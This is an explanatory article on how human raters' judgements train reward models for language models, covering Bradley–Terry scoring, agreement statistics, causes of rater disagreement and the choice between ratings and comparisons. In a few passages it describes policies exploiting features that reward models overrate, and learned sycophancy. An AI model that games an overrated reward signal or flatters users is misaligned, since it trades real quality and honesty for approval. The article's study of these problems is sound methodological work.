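# Human feedback on ambiguous tasks in reward modelling

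## How people's judgements become a reward model

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge the system's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it mainly on the large language models behind chatbots. The people who judge the answers are raters, though papers also call them annotators, evaluators or labellers.

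Raters often have an easy choice. If one answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney, careful raters will agree. They can differ when the task is ambiguous, and there are three kinds of ambiguous task. The request may be unclear, as when someone asks for "a short summary" and might mean two sentences or two paragraphs. The standard may be contested. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Or the answer may be hard to check, as with a long research plan. On such tasks, "human approval does not indicate correctness" (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

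### From a prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes two poems, A and B. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different answers. A rater reads both poems and prefers A. The prompt, the preferred poem and the rejected one become one entry in the dataset. Some raters also record how strong their preference is, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

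Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask for judgements because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a judgement only compares one answer with another, so the preferred answer may just be clearer or less wrong, and sometimes both are wrong.

Companies usually buy these judgements from data vendors. Lambert describes a fairly small contract that costs around 500,000 US dollars and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor first agree on a detailed document of instructions, corner cases and priorities, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The answers being judged should come from the current policy or a closely related model, because models write in different patterns and judgements about one model's answers are a less reliable guide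 to another's.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, a score for a given prompt and answer. After training on the raters' judgements, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Developers need this because a policy may write millions of answers during training, more than any workforce could rate.

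In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so that the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage. KL measures how much the two policies' answer probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those the raters judged.

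A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This works well when the scores are accurate, but it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have some feature that the reward model scores far too highly. A user who receives one answer at random meets that feature 2% of the time. With 100 answers, the probability that at least one has the feature is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, and the user then receives an answer that has it. Reinforcement learning favours overrated answers in the same way, but more gradually.

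### From votes and ratings to rewards

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

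Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the raters really made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

summed over all the comparisons. Only differences enter the formula. If one added 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, no prediction would change, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also fixes how closely choices follow rewards; a number called the rationality parameter, written β, can multiply the difference and let that vary.

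Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess quality, counts DPO and RLHF among the standard tools. DPO relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so any problems with that assumption affect it too.

For ratings, where a rater gives one answer a score $s$ on a scale such as 1 to 5, the standard objective is squared-error regression. The reward model minimises

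$$(r(x,y) - s)^2$$

summed over all the ratings. If several people rate the same answer, the prediction with the smallest error is their mean. An answer with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 therefore has a target of 3.4, and so does an answer with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Three people loved the former answer and two hated it, while everyone found the latter passable. The reward model learns the same number for both.

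Comparisons lose information in much the same way. Say 100 raters compare the two goldfish poems and 70 prefer A. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted chance of preferring A equals the observed share, 0.7. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

At least two different groups of people could have produced the 70–30 vote for poem A over poem B. Perhaps everyone would prefer A on a careful reading, but each rater, being tired or hurried, has a 30% chance of picking the wrong poem. Or perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 70 people like A's rhymes while 30 prefer B's plainer verse. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, and training produces the same policy. That policy suits everybody if the 30 votes were mistakes, but if they were matters of taste, 30 people in every 100 will keep getting the kind of poem they like less, and nothing in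 the reward model distinguishes them from careless raters. Asking the same people again would separate the cases, because careless raters would repeat their choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters with settled tastes would always repeat theirs. Reward models that predict a spread of scores are one attempt to keep such information.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random errors are mistakes that lean in no particular direction. They do some damage to a reward model, but more data repairs most of it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, but one in five clicks selects the wrong answer. The recorded split is then 62 to 38, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.49. A still leads, and enough votes would make that lead clear.

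Systematic bias leans one way. Take a pair in which the better answer deserves a lead of 0.4, and suppose that raters, without meaning to, add 1.0 to the other answer because it is longer. The better answer now trails by 0.6 in the raters' eyes. Under the Bradley–Terry model it wins $\sigma(-0.6)$ of the votes, about 35%, where without the bias it would have won about 60%. The effect of collecting more votes is easiest to see in the chance that a majority picks the better answer:

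| Votes on the pair | Random error only | With 1.0 added for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 16% |
| 101 | 98% | 0.1% |

A hundred or so votes nearly guarantee the right ranking if raters make only random errors, but the wrong one if they also have the length bias. With that bias, the 95% confidence interval for the better answer's share runs from roughly 26% to 45% after 100 votes, and narrows to within a percentage point of 35% after 10,000. The interval measures how much the share would move if more of the same raters voted, so a narrower interval doesn't show whether those raters favour length.

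Many datasets hold only one judgement per pair and grow by adding prompts. This does not protect against bias, because reward models easily learn simple patterns, such as a preference for longer answers that recurs over thousands of prompts. The biases Lambert lists include verbosity, formatting habits, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Lambert considers verbosity and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, and the remedies work unevenly.

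Averaging raters' votes recovers the signal when their disagreement is mostly random error. Ghafouri and colleagues say this happens when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist across time and context, and use an interface that captures those views without distorting them. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly where one answer is clearly better. Ambiguous tasks are the most likely to violate them.

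### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check how often raters agree before training on their judgements. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgement. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 answers as acceptable or harmful, and each calls 90 of them acceptable. If they both call the same 85 answers acceptable and the same 5 harmful, they agree on 90%. But two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions, without reading the answers, would on average agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

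Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In the example kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Had both raters used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

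Kappa in this basic form needs exactly two raters, and it counts any mismatch as a full one. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of raters, with items that some of them skipped, and with scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer and $D_e$ the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For numerical ratings the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. Take four answers with two ratings each: 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 2 and 1, 1 and 2. The raters match exactly on only one answer, so percentage agreement is a miserable 25%. Yet the average squared difference is 0.75 within answers and 4.82 across the whole set, which makes alpha 0.84. The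 two people have much the same opinion of all four answers and differ by a point here and there.

None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. In the length example, two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time without the bias and 54% with it. If raters added 3.0 for length instead of 1.0, agreement would rise to 87%, nearly all of it on the worse answer. A developer who chose raters by agreement alone would therefore choose the most biased ones. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Different raters of the goldfish poems would agree with one another about 58% of the time whether the minority votes were mistakes or differences in taste, so a developer would have to examine the causes of disagreement to tell which they were.

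### Where people still judge answers

By late 2026 a good deal of training no longer needs a person's verdict on each answer. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical result with the known solution. Lambert shows how far this reaches with the goldfish poem itself, adding the instruction that each sentence start with the letter g. A program can check the letter. It cannot check whether the poem is any good. (Lambert thinks the poem written under the constraint is also the better one; another reader might not.)

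For such qualities, *JudgmentBench* describes two dominant forms of supervision, human-style preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a good answer to a given prompt. An AI judge usually decides which criteria an answer meets, and the results add up to a reward. Researchers have reported that policies trained on rubrics follow instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models.

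People still take part in this process, but many now work at an earlier stage. *RAR^2* (2026), a study of rubrics as rewards, cites rubrics written by experts in medicine and other professional fields. *JudgmentBench* notes that developers also use preference data to train the models that write rubrics. Raters' shared preference for longer answers could reach a policy this way too. Researchers in this area often assume that rubrics generated from reference answers are roughly as informative as rubrics from specialists. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tries to close the gap between the rubrics that models write for themselves and those that people write.

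Human judgement is also used to evaluate the AI judges, whose verdicts can vary considerably from one run to the next. *RAR^2* reports that its training signal agrees with human experts more than 95% of the time. That is a strong result if the experts' verdicts were evenly split, but if they had marked nine in ten criteria as met, a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 90% of the time.

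The leading laboratories still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, also draws on human judgement, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The same paper warns that answers are growing longer and more complex, and that people judging them under time pressure make errors which training then builds into the model. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing the finished system in use. The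 weak points they list in that supervision include biased judgement, contested values and the difficulty of checking work beyond the checker's expertise.

No one outside the companies knows how much of the feedback behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences released for models are the HelpSteer series from the chip maker NVIDIA.

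## Finding why raters disagree and what clearer instructions can settle

Before buying a hundred thousand comparisons, a developer can buy a few hundred and have several raters judge each pair of answers. Two or three people then read the pairs on which the raters split and write down what seems to have caused each disagreement. The reading is slow, but it costs little compared with the main contract and can save the developer from paying for thousands of comparisons that raters dispute for the same reason.

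Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest asking whether disagreement in such a pilot came from the task's design or from a mistake or ambiguity in the guidelines, and whether more explanation would settle it or the task depends on people's own judgement. They also warn that raters make some plain mistakes even on tasks that depend on taste.

### Three ways for a task to be ambiguous

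An unclear request leaves out something the user cares about. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a 2026 study of how language models handle ambiguity, defines what is missing as a set of details, none of them superfluous, that would leave only one right answer. In the study's example, a user mentions performance and seniority without explaining how to measure performance, what makes someone senior, or where the cut-off lies. With two options for each, the request could mean eight different things, and raters who interpret it differently may disagree however carefully they read. Leaving out details that the user doesn't care about is not a problem, because any reasonable assumption will do.

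When the standard is contested, people may want different answers even if the request is clear. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Twenty Malaysians marked answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people and three answers for each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won a majority, so training towards a single winner would discard an answer that most of its raters had accepted.

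That figure is weaker evidence of contested standards than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers on coherent local, practical or cultural grounds.

Answers that are hard to check can divide even experts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law (a kappa of 0.503) and science (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348), so taste probably explains a good part of the disagreement, even about long reports.

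### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of answers. For MultiPref, 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific compared about 10,000 pairs, with four people judging each pair. They chose an answer or called a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States judged 12,000 pairs, with three to five people judging each pair. They saw both answers but scored each one separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned those scores into preferences, counting a gap of one point as slight and a larger gap as significant. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

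They counted preferences as diverging when raters preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. There is some reason to discount slight preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance.

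By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 had diverging preferences. Cohen's kappa, weighted to count large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If we count only the pairs where at least one rater significantly preferred each answer, the shares fall to 11% and 15%, and HelpSteer2 has the higher share. The rate of disagreement evidently depends in part on what raters can record on the form.

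Such rates could also come from carelessness. If one answer were plainly better and each of four raters had a 10% chance of clicking the wrong one, they would still fail to agree unanimously on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). So Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed with one another. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The remedies in the last column are not part of their list.

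| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Clarify the request |
| Length | 38% | 44% | State the criterion, or keep the disagreement |
| Format | 20% | 32% | State the criterion, or keep the disagreement |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Keep the disagreement |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Clarify who is asking |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | State the policy |
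| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Check whether the task is possible |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | State the policy |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | State the policy |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% | Fix the mistake |

The rows on refusals show how much the mix of causes depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection about harmful requests, and two causes that are common there did not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample. A developer therefore can't rely on these percentages and needs to run a pilot on its own prompts. The samples are also small, so if a cause appears in 20 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

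Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' errors. Their coding supports a somewhat weaker claim. They used only three coders, who agreed moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58) and coded only disputed pairs. Nearly any two answers differ in length, so a coder could attribute a disagreement to length when a rater had clicked the wrong button. In a pilot, a developer can guard against this by asking raters for a one-line reason and by mixing in some undisputed pairs to see how often coders find the same "causes" in them.

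### What each cause calls for

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model describes itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it shows the database's command prompt and waits for input. The developer could tell raters to assume that the user wants a simulation, and the raters would probably then agree with each other. But the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it would learn that everybody who types this sentence wants a simulation. It is safer to clarify the prompt itself, for instance by adding "reply exactly as the command line would".

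If the developer can't change the prompts users write, they can tell raters to favour answers that ask what the user meant, or answers that cover several readings. Automatic judges may score one kind higher. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to underspecified prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification.

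Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and another explained in 53 that it depends on the person. If people will read the answers on a watch, the developer can settle the disagreement by stating that shorter is better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes another problem with comparisons, which is that two answers usually differ in many ways at once and the vote doesn't record which difference mattered. A stated criterion helps with this too, and the signal is clearer when the two answers differ in little besides that criterion.

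Instructions to raters need to state a policy on refusals. One MultiPref prompt was a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal, and the other was an enthusiastic answer. Raters can apply a stated rule about violence in fiction, but if they have to invent one for each pair, the trained model will learn inconsistent rules.

When raters disagree over matters of taste, the developer can keep every vote rather than try to resolve the disagreement. Another prompt asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". One answer opens with a mumbling pot and the other with a kitchen-bramble, and no guideline will settle which is better. But keeping every vote is not enough on its own, because Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree.

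Some disagreements come from raters' mistakes, which they can reduce by checking the answers. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one answer gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who didn't know this could easily prefer that answer because its explanation sounded confident. The rater could find the mistake with a search engine, but even careful raters with good tools miss some errors.

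### How much the remedies help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested written guidance while building a family of open reward models. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what users would want from a good answer, and how to judge this particular pair. The same raters then labelled three comparable batches, each with a different amount of help. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, and training on the new labels raised that score:

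| What the raters had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The notes as well | 1.1 |
| The notes and a full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 3.2 |

The notes account for 0.7 points and the protocol for another 2.1. In an earlier check, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the notes could be mostly due to chance differences between batches, but the gain from the protocol is too large to explain that way. The protocol required raters to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, which suggests that helping raters check answers did more good than telling them what to value.

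That result may not carry over to matters of taste, because Liu and colleagues prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that raters couldn't decide. In some pairs, the user's question was vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. Some preferences stayed ill-defined even with the notes and the protocol. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, and that writing specifications for each pair in advance helped to avoid this. They give no figures for these findings.

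Their notes could still help a developer sort a large dataset by cause. When people checked 500 of them, they accepted the controversy label 90.6% of the time and the objectivity label 87.4% of the time. About one pair in eight would therefore be missorted by objectivity. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which pairs to read first, but too high for choosing which ones to discard.

Written criteria can also be specific to each task. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, people with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model scored answers against it where a simple rule was not enough. A person then checked each pair of answers against the rubric, and the dataset kept only the pairs where that person agreed with the automatic verdict. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, gives each item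 its own written criterion and reports agreement between raters of 0.701 (Krippendorff's alpha).

Neither project shows how much disagreement the criteria settled. *Omni-Reward* used a small group of PhD students and removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because raters reached no consensus. A fair test would give the same pairs to similar raters with and without the criteria, and include every pair in the results.

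Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to teach raters the rule that the reward model assumes. Their raters compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a map. Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal five moves away adds 50, and collecting a coin one move in the wrong direction adds 1. In clip A, the vehicle uses three moves to get the coin and head back toward the goal, scoring −2. In clip B, it makes three moves straight toward the goal, scoring −3. A rater who judges by partial return, the total points in each clip, prefers A. A rater who judges by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones, prefers B, because that route will finish on 45 points and the other on 44. If the reward model assumes one rule and raters follow the other, it will misinterpret their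 choices.

Each group had ten raters, and training moved them significantly towards the rule they had learned. On a new kind of map, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because working out regret had tired people. On the original map, reward models learned poorly from the raters trained in partial return, even though training had brought those raters closer to the rule.

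Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved raters towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. On a map with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved raters significantly towards regret instead. Developers should therefore test a new wording before relying on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single answers, for which the differences between these rules largely disappear.

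### When instructions impose the designer's standard

Strict rules can make raters agree without improving their judgements. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders applied the rules faithfully and did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A guide for raters that equates length with helpfulness would likewise produce agreement without better judgements.

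The benchmark gains in *Skywork-Reward-V2* don't fully resolve this objection. Liu and colleagues suspect that clear, verified preferences helped partly because the benchmark makers also built their test pairs to demanding standards. The Skywork reward models may match the benchmark makers' idea of a good answer better without matching what users want any better.

A developer who leaves the standard unwritten still influences the outcome by choosing the raters, the prompts and the question. Each rater then applies a private standard, which others can't inspect and criticise as they could a written one. Kraus and Kroll would fit guidelines to the task. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so a guideline should remove all disagreement. Labelling pictures also allows clear rules, though a few pictures are ambiguous. Judging whether a sentence is sexist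 depends on the labeller's background and beliefs. Here they recommend clear procedures and practice rounds, but would leave the concept itself to people's ordinary understanding.

A developer can test whether a new instruction has replaced the users' standard with the designer's by asking some users who have never seen the guide to judge a sample of the same pairs. It has if raters now agree more with one another but less with those users. That may be intended for a safety policy, but it is usually a mistake for tone or length.

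### Whether to train on disputed pairs

Some pairs stay disputed after all this, and the developer has to decide whether to train on them. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found a drawback to discarding them. They took an existing dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, where the votes might be 11–11 on one pair and 22–0 on another. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the whole dataset, and one chosen at random.

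The reward model was most accurate when trained on the set with a range of agreement levels, and by far the least accurate when trained on the set with the lowest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor attribute this to how much the two summaries in each pair differ in quality. Raters agree easily when one summary is much worse, for example because of broken grammar. A reward model trained only on such pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality.

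The advantage was uneven, though. Against experts' ratings of news summaries, the model trained on the spread set had a higher correlation on coherence (0.54, against 0.35 for the high-agreement model) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51), but a much lower one on factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The test pairs were also a random sample of the original dataset, so they resembled the spread set more than the high-agreement set, which may have favoured the model trained on the spread set.

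*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots that play characters, compared reward models trained on answer pairs where three reviewers agreed unanimously with models trained on pairs that had a single review. The data with lower agreement still worked well for predicting which answers people find engaging, but the paper cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which reward models got worse as the share of ambiguous pairs grew, and it recommends filtering out such pairs. The ambiguous pairs in that simulation had a random preference probability between 40% and 60%, so a model could learn almost nothing from them. Real pairs can be close because both answers are good in different ways, and a reward model may learn something from them.

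*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also supports selection. A small language model labelled pairs. A larger model scored 70.0 on the paper's accuracy measure when trained on the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident, compared with 66.7 when trained on all the small model's labels and 65.7 when trained on human labels. However, the selection was based on one model's confidence, which may have little to do with whether people agree.

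Among people, too, agreement does not always track difficulty. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test automatic judges of AI agents, raters agreed more on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain (an alpha of 0.545) than on the other 109 (0.270). Yet filtering the pairs with automatic judges raised agreement but hardly changed the raters' average confidence. The filter had removed pairs on which raters disagreed, but the pairs that remained were not all easy.

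A developer can find out whether disputed pairs help on its own task by training two small reward models, one with those pairs and one without. The result can depend on the choice of test pairs. In *CharacterFlywheel*, training seemed to bring almost no improvement when each test pair had one reviewer, and the gains showed only on pairs where three reviewers agreed.

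## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

Once the instructions are settled, the developer has to choose whether to collect ratings or comparisons.

Comparisons can capture a shared preference that ratings miss when raters use the scale differently. Suppose everyone thinks answer B is a little better than answer A, say 7.5 against 6.5 on a private ten-point sense of quality, but the form has a five-point scale. A lenient rater who gives a 4 to anything above 6 scores both answers 4, and a strict rater who gives a 4 only to answers above 8 scores both 3. If the lenient rater happens to get A and the strict rater gets B, A receives the higher score, although both people think B is better. Only a rater whose cutoff between 3 and 4 falls near 7 would score B higher. In a comparison, all three would pick B.

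A comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was, or whether either answer was good. A pair that would be rated 5 and 1 gives the same result as a pair that would be rated 3 and 2, unless the form also asks about strength of preference. Ratings record the size of the difference, and a developer can correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's average, if each rater has scored many answers and the answers are of similar quality across raters.

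### How many ratings a ranking needs

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculated how much harder it is to rank answers when raters have private thresholds for approval. In their model, all raters agree on the order of the answers and never make mistakes. Each answer has a quality between 0 and 1, and each rater approves of every answer above a single threshold, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

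A rater can separate two answers only if the threshold falls between them. If 100 answers lie at random on the scale, neighbours are about 0.01 apart on average, so roughly one rater in 100 can separate a typical pair. The closest pair is usually only about 0.0001 apart, and it takes around 10,000 raters to find one who can separate them. The number of raters needed for a near-perfect ranking therefore grows with the square of the number of answers. For a perfect ranking, the expected number is infinite because two answers can be arbitrarily close. Sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ judgements, or about 660 for 100 answers.

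When there are many more raters than answers, the remaining error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[F] \approx \frac{2n^2}{m}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $m$ the number of raters. $F$ is the total number of places by which the answers are out of order in the worst case. The densities $f_X$ and $f_Y$ describe where the answers and the thresholds lie, and $Y$ is a randomly drawn threshold. The last factor equals 1 when thresholds and answers have the same distribution. In that case, with 100 answers and 10,000 raters, $F$ is about 2, so one pair of neighbouring answers may be swapped. With 1,000 raters, $F$ is just under 20.

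Longer scales reduce the number of raters needed. A seven-point scale gives each rater six thresholds instead of one, which in this model divides the number of raters needed by six, to about 1,700. Bunched answers increase the number. If all the answers lie in the upper half of the range while the thresholds are spread evenly across the whole range, the developer needs twice as many raters.

Villemaud and colleagues expect mistakes and real disagreement to make ranking even harder. Their figure for comparisons is also optimistic, because it assumes that anyone can order any two answers, however close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons picked the same answer only 68.0% of the time overall. Raters in their theoretical model also never return, whereas a data vendor's raters may judge hundreds of answers and so reveal their thresholds. A reward model learns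 from patterns across thousands of prompts, so it doesn't need a perfect ranking of 100 answers to any one of them. The theory gives a good reason to prefer comparisons for fine distinctions, but the gap in practice is probably much smaller than 10,000 against 660.

### Preferences that change with the question

Thresholds explain ties and mix-ups between raters, but not why one person would value A above B and then choose B. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people do this in experiments with pairs of bets, published in 1971. For example, a 90% chance of winning $4 and a 30% chance of winning $12 are worth the same on average. Faced with bets like these, many people chose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people think first about the amounts of money when they name a price, and more about the chance of winning when they choose.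 On this view, they have a constructed preference, which they form while answering and which depends on what the question brings to mind.

Seeing the options together can also change which one people prefer. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee described an experiment with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the one in good condition and $20 for the torn one, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27. Hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little to people who had no other dictionary to compare it with.

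It is often hard to tell whether an AI system's answer is complete without seeing another answer. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) had people judge pairs of messages and other actions that AI agents had drafted for a user. For each draft, raters marked whether it leaked private information and whether it left out something relevant, and then they said which draft they preferred. They didn't see the full record of emails, calendars and other material behind the drafts, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other draft contained the missing fact. A rater who saw only one draft would usually have had no way to notice the omission.

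A developer who cares about omissions has a reason to show raters two answers, since one answer can reveal what the other left out. Users normally see one answer at a time, which can make ratings seem more realistic, but an omission leaves users worse off even if they never learn of it.

### Five hundred pairs in both formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) seems to be the first systematic test of ratings and comparisons on general chatbot answers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model far behind current ones. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their judgements. Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

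The two formats gave different results on about 59% of the pairs. Regrouping the published figures shows what kind of differences these were:

| Result on the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| A winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

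In three quarters of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The design of the forms explains some of these. About 80% of the answers scored above 4 on the seven-point scale, so most fell within the top three scores and equal ratings were common. The comparison form, meanwhile, discouraged ties with the words "Use Sparingly" on the tie button.

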